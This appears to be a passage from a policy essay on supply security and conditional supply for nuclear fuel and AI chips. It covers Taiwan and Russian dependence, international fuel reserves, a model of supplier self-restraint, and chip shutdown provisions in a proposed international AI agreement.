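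Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, said in November 2026 that it would be "extremely difficult" for the United States to expand nuclear power greatly without Russian supplies (Reuters, *Russia says US, despite current sanctions, will likely need more*). He has an obvious interest in saying so, but if the new plants are late, Congress may come under pressure to extend the waivers. An extension would make those plants less profitable.

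### An earthquake or a blockade in Taiwan

A sole supplier can also fail without anyone intending it. Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in a few industrial parks in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and which China claims as its territory.

Recent earthquakes have caused only short interruptions. TSMC estimated its losses, after insurance, at about $90 million from a large earthquake off Taiwan's east coast in April 2024, and about $160 million from a weaker one in January 2025. The second cost more partly because it struck closer to important factories. These losses are small for a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, but they are a poor guide to the effects of an earthquake strong enough to wreck a factory, which would take years to rebuild.

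A blockade would do far more harm. A 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association forecast that American output would fall by 11 per cent if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving, according to Jacobs in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical*. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5 per cent, but American output by only about 3 per cent. The gap between the two American figures suggests how uncertain such forecasts are. In addition, the association represents companies that were seeking government money for American factories.

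TSMC is spreading its production, though slowly. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona to $265 billion, for ten chip factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. Even when all of these are finished, only about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity will be in the United States, according to *Course à l'IA* (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The first factory already makes chips for Nvidia and Apple. The second should begin volume production in late 2027, and the third is due to receive its equipment in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026).

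Packaging will take longer. TSMC's first advanced packaging plant in Arizona is not due to begin mass production until 2028, according to MForum.ru's *Микроэлектроника* (2026), so AI chips made there may still have to go to Taiwan for packaging before they can be used. New sites have problems too. In 2025 a power failure at a gas supplier stopped the Arizona factory for several hours and ruined thousands of wafers. TSMC has also slowed its projects in Japan and Germany.

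Until the late 2020s, the Arizona plants would offset the loss of Taiwan's supply only slightly. After that, they might keep the most urgent work going, but most buyers would still face a severe shortage.

### Safer supply and easier control

Spreading production protects buyers from accidents but can make export controls harder to enforce. Suppose a factory has a 2 per cent chance each year of closing for months. If a second factory of the same size faces the same risk independently, the chance that both close in the same year is 0.04 per cent. But if the two are in different countries, and each government independently has a 95 per cent chance of refusing a forbidden sale, the chance that at least one allows it is about 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single supplier.

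The second drawback depends on which country hosts the new factory. A plant in Arizona adds no new government that could approve a sale to China against American wishes. A plant in Japan or Germany would add one, but it would probably cooperate. The worst choice would be a country that rejected the rule, because its government could protect forbidden sales or seize the factory.

An agreement that also bound the United States would become harder to enforce against it as its chip supply became more secure, because every factory that opens in Arizona weakens any threat by Taiwan to withhold chips from an American violator. Taiwan also has reason for caution, since many Taiwanese believe that the world's need for their chips encourages other countries to defend them. Its economy minister said in July 2026 that American capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus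 Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

The number of factories matters less for counting chips than for refusing sales. Inspectors would need more staff to watch ten sites than two, but they could still get a complete count if every host let them in.

Governments can reduce the conflict by spreading out factories while leaving only a few companies to make the machines inside them. Orano's planned plant in Tennessee will use centrifuges from a company it co-owns with Urenco, so the plant can replace Russian enrichment without anyone else learning to build centrifuges. TSMC's new factories likewise depend on ASML for EUV machines. But a fire at the machine maker could delay new factories everywhere. Existing factories could keep running while their spare parts lasted.

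Centrus, by contrast, is building its own centrifuges in the United States. It calls its supply chain "unobligated", meaning that no foreign supplier has limited it to peaceful use, so the US government can use the uranium for military purposes as well as in power stations. Urenco's technology came to New Mexico under a treaty that limits it to peaceful use. The Centrus plant would give the United States a safer supply with fewer restrictions, but it would also remove one of the few remaining supplier conditions that could be used to hold a nuclear-armed country to an international rule.

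## Can buyers be given a supply they can trust?

Conditional supply works only if a buyer who obeys the rule gets the goods. A country that expects to lose its fuel or chips over an unrelated trade dispute gains little by obeying. It also has good reason to build its own factories, which would later free it from the rule. Buyers have had reason to doubt their supply. The United States stopped taking new orders for enriched uranium in 1974, changed the terms of India's Tarapur contract 15 years after signing it, and blocked sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 before allowing them again in July.

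A supplier that wants to enforce a rule has to convince buyers that it will cut off violators and nobody else. Each time it refuses to supply a buyer for some other reason, this becomes harder to believe.

### Why a supplier might limit its own power

Clayton and colleagues show that a dominant supplier can gain by committing to limit its demands. In their model, other countries decide how far to rely on the supplier before it makes those demands. In the simplest version, the supplier then takes everything a country gains from trading with it. Countries anticipate this and cut themselves off, which leaves the supplier with no power. If the supplier commits to taking a small enough share of the gains, countries keep trading with it and both sides do better.

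Suppose a country can rely on a foreign supplier or build its own plant. Relying on the supplier is worth $10 billion a year to the country, and having its own plant is worth $6 billion. If it builds no plant and then loses the supplier, it gets only $1 billion from makeshift alternatives, so the supplier can demand up to $9 billion to keep supplying it. The table shows what each side gets, in billions of dollars.

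| Buyer's choice | Supplier can demand anything | Supplier can demand at most 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on the supplier | Buyer 1, supplier 9 | Buyer 8, supplier 2 |
| Build its own plant | Buyer 6, supplier 0 | Buyer 6, supplier 0 |

If nothing restrains the supplier, the buyer builds the plant and the supplier earns nothing. With the limit, the buyer prefers to rely on the supplier, which earns $2 billion.

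The buyer also has to believe that the supplier will keep to the limit, because the supplier will be tempted to break it once the buyer has no plant. In this example, the buyer should accept dependence only if it thinks the chance that the supplier will keep its word is above 71 per cent. Even if the supplier asked for nothing, the buyer would need to put that chance at 56 per cent. Below 56 per cent, no offer is generous enough, and the supplier has to make its promise more credible.

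The model assumes that the hegemon can bind itself. Clayton and colleagues suggest that organisations such as the World Trade Organization serve this purpose, and that a powerful country can benefit from rules that restrain only itself. They also think that China under Xi and the United States under Trump have become less committed to such rules, which would help explain why so many governments now want to depend on them less.

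### Fuel reserves in Kazakhstan, Russia and the United States

Governments have tried to make the supply of nuclear fuel more trustworthy by putting some of it outside the supplier's control. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s did not lead to any such arrangement. According to a chapter in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, a collection edited by Yudin (2011), the United States urged Iran in the 1970s to turn a planned reprocessing plant into a multinational project and invite Pakistan to join. Interest revived after Iran's secret enrichment plant came to light, and between 2005 and 2007 governments, companies and others made about a dozen proposals. Three were for reserves of low-enriched uranium, the kind most reactors use.

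| Reserve | Size | Main conditions for the buyer | Who approves a release | Who could still block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA bank, Kazakhstan | 90 tonnes | Safeguards in good order and no other source | IAEA director general | Kazakhstan, or the countries on the route |
| Russian reserve, Angarsk | 120 tonnes | Safeguards in good order and a cut-off for political reasons | IAEA director general | Russia |
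| American reserve | Up to 17 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, to be diluted | No enrichment or reprocessing of its own | US government | US government |

The IAEA owns the uranium in its bank in Kazakhstan, so it can sell without a supplier's agreement. According to Jawerth's *Fully Stocked and Operational*, donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036. The stock would fill the core of one large reactor or supply three routine partial refuellings. Part of it came from France and part from Kazakhstan, which had its uranium enriched in Russia.

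A country can buy from the bank only if exceptional circumstances have disrupted its fuel supply and it cannot get fuel anywhere else. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA's latest report must have found no diversion of that material, and the agency's governing board must not be considering a safeguards problem there. The buyer pays the full cost of replacing the fuel it takes, and needs the IAEA's consent to enrich the fuel further, reprocess it or pass it on.

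Under these conditions, an international official makes the decision. The board, whose members are governments, including the main suppliers, still has some influence, because a country loses its eligibility while the board is considering a problem, before anyone has established a violation. India would not have qualified during the Tarapur dispute, because it refused to open all its facilities to inspectors.

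Delivery depends on other governments too. Kazakhstan is landlocked, so the IAEA signed transit agreements with both Russia and China. If one refused to let a shipment through, the agency could try the other.

Russia's reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, was ready by the end of 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Russian nuclear fuel reserve in place* (2010). The IAEA valued the stock at more than $300 million when the reserve opened. Russia paid for the stock and covers the running costs, while buyers pay the market price. Harvey writes in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk* that the reserve holds two full reactor loads, though by the IAEA's measure it holds closer to one and a third.

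Russia's representative to the IAEA said "no one can interfere" with the director general's decisions on Angarsk. Russia also promised in advance to issue the export licences. But the uranium is in Russia, and the IAEA could not remove it if a Russian government broke that promise.

The American offer was stricter. The National Academies report that the United States announced its reserve in 2006 for countries that give up enrichment and reprocessing. The reserve belongs to the US government, so it offers little protection to a buyer who mainly fears an American embargo.

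The operator of the Kazakh bank says in The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* that no one has asked for fuel since the bank opened in December 2019. No country had signed up for the Angarsk reserve by March 2010, before it opened, and no country is publicly known to have drawn on it or on the American reserve since. Reserves can be valuable as insurance even if nobody draws on them, so a better test is whether they have persuaded any country to give up enrichment, and there is no clear example of that.

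One likely reason is that the Kazakh and Russian stocks are small. Together they would provide about seven partial refuellings. That could keep a small nuclear programme running through a short dispute, but a country with seven reactors could use up both stocks in a year or two, too soon to outlast a long embargo. The buyer would also need a company willing to turn the uranium into fuel rods, and few countries make them.

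### Sharing an enrichment plant

Other proposals dealt with enrichment itself. Russia and Kazakhstan founded the International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk in 2007, and Ukraine and Armenia joined later. Members get assured access to enrichment without learning the technology and remain free to develop their own, according to the IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre*. The centre was never meant to sell enrichment on a large commercial scale. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine shows the danger of relying on a shared plant in one member's territory.

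Germany proposed a multinational enrichment plant on a site that no single supplier would control. Britain suggested an "enrichment bond", under which a supplier's government would legally bind itself in advance to allow exports, with the IAEA as guarantor. The bond comes closest to the self-restraint in Clayton and colleagues' model, because the supplier gives up its right to refuse before any dispute begins. Britain now offers such a guarantee for enrichment services.

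### The argument for equal rights

Many countries without enrichment plants distrusted all these proposals. Yudin describes three objections: that suppliers wanted to take away a right guaranteed by Article IV of the NPT, that they were forming a cartel to corner the market, and that they were adding a new inequality to a treaty that already lets five countries keep nuclear weapons. In 2009 the Non-Aligned states, a large group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American countries, rejected any attempt to discourage peaceful nuclear activities on the grounds of their "alleged 'sensitivity'".

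The objection has force because enrichment was already spread unevenly. Besides the large commercial suppliers, Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Japan and Pakistan had small enrichment plants in 2015 (Arms Control Association, 2015). A country that gave up enrichment would accept a limit that Japan and Brazil, which also have no nuclear weapons, had not accepted.

Supporters of the reserves responded by making them voluntary. Countries can use the Kazakh and Russian stocks without giving up any right to enrich. This removed much of the legal objection, but it also let a country have both the insurance and its own enrichment plant. Harvey thinks the critics were right about the suppliers' motives, because governments promoting the reserves did want fewer national enrichment plants and, unable to get a ban, hoped to attract countries away from enrichment.

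Iran is the hardest case. It bought a share in the French-led Eurodif plant in the 1970s but never received enriched uranium from it, and Iranian officials have cited this as a reason to enrich at home. This is a reasonable argument for not trusting one supplier, but a weaker explanation for building an enrichment plant in secret when the country had no working power reactor to fuel. Iran's programme had done most to inspire the guarantee offered by the Angarsk reserve, but its safeguards violations made the country ineligible.

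For most countries with one or two reactors, an enrichment plant costs far more than buying fuel. A government that still wants one may care about independence or prestige, or want the option of building a bomb. A better fuel guarantee addresses only the concern about independence.

### Chips that a seller might switch off

Buyers of AI chips also worry that someone might be able to interfere with the chips after delivery. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that bypasses its normal security. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or let someone disable them remotely, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Nvidia strongly denied that the chips contained any backdoor.

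No public evidence shows that Nvidia was lying, and Beijing had its own reason to discourage purchases, since it wanted companies to use Chinese chips. But a chip contains tens of billions of transistors, so a buyer cannot easily check that nothing is hidden among them.

American proposals made the suspicion more plausible. The version of the Chip Security Act introduced in May 2025 would have required location checks within 180 days and a study of further measures, including ways to reduce a chip's performance. It did not require a remote off switch, and it prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That prohibition might reassure an American company, but a foreign government would still depend on American officials to apply the process fairly.

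Allies have similar concerns about other American technology. CSIS notes that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered or backed away from buying the F-35 fighter, partly because they fear American control through its software, though cost also mattered. In the 1990s a US plan for the Clipper chip, an encryption device that would have given the government access to users' keys, led European and Asian firms to market alternatives.

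CSIS expects chip companies in Europe and Israel to benefit if buyers lose trust in American products. They are unlikely to benefit quickly, because none of them sells a close match for Nvidia's best chips. Distrust may have more effect on long-term decisions, such as whether a government pays for a domestic chip industry.

Changes in American policy add to the problem. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, calls recent policy "inconsistent and mercurial". It argues that the changes make planning difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan, whose companies are part of the supply chain. It advises American allies to spread their digital infrastructure among like-minded countries rather than rely on systems they do not control.

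### What a proposed AI agreement would guarantee

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* offers members access to chips as a reward for joining. Sales between members would have a "presumption of approval", meaning that the agreement's technical body would normally allow them. This promise is limited because the draft does not oblige anyone to sell. A government could still refuse an export for its own reasons, and a company could sell to someone else.

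The technical body would have to approve each transfer of chips, and the United States and China, as the first members of the executive council, could each veto its decisions. A formal finding that a country had broken the agreement would need both of them to agree, so either one could block a purchase without such a finding.

Chip-making machines fall under a stricter rule, with no presumption of approval. This rule resembles the suppliers' policy on enrichment plants, and countries without a chip industry could object to it for the same reason. The draft treats countries more equally than the NPT does in one respect, since its limits on training AI would also bind the United States and China.

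Members could also lose the use of chips they already had. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off, even without evidence of a violation. The draft allows for devices to let the executive council disable chips remotely in such cases. A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself, and the council would then decide the case. The country could not appeal to a court or any other independent body.

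The executive council could change the agreement's terms without the consent of other members, much as the United States changed its conditions for nuclear fuel in 1978. A country that objected could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment.

The draft also mentions stronger options that it does not adopt. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's chips, or chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep running. Either design would let a single government stop the chips. The United States and China might restrain each other, because each could retaliate, but a smaller country without a switch of its own would have no such protection.

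Requiring several governments to agree on a shutdown would make the supply safer. Suppose three governments vote independently, each with a 10 per cent chance of voting to shut down an innocent buyer and an 80 per cent chance of voting to shut down a violator.

| Votes needed for a shutdown | Chance of shutting down an innocent buyer | Chance of shutting down a violator |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 27% | 99% |
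| Two of three | 3% | 90% |
| Three of three | 0.1% | 51% |

Requiring votes from two of the three governments instead of one would remove most of the danger to innocent buyers and weaken enforcement only slightly. Requiring all three would let about half of violators escape. But three close allies might almost always vote the same way, so the choice of governments would matter as much as the number of votes required.

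None of this would force a supplier to deliver new chips. A stockpile like the one in Kazakhstan would work poorly because chips become outdated within a few years. Britain's enrichment bond is easier to adapt. A government that controls a chokepoint could promise in advance to license exports to any member that an international inspectorate had certified, and give up its right to refuse for other reasons. It could still break the promise, but doing so would violate the agreement, and other members could respond by withholding the memory, machines or minerals that its industry needs.
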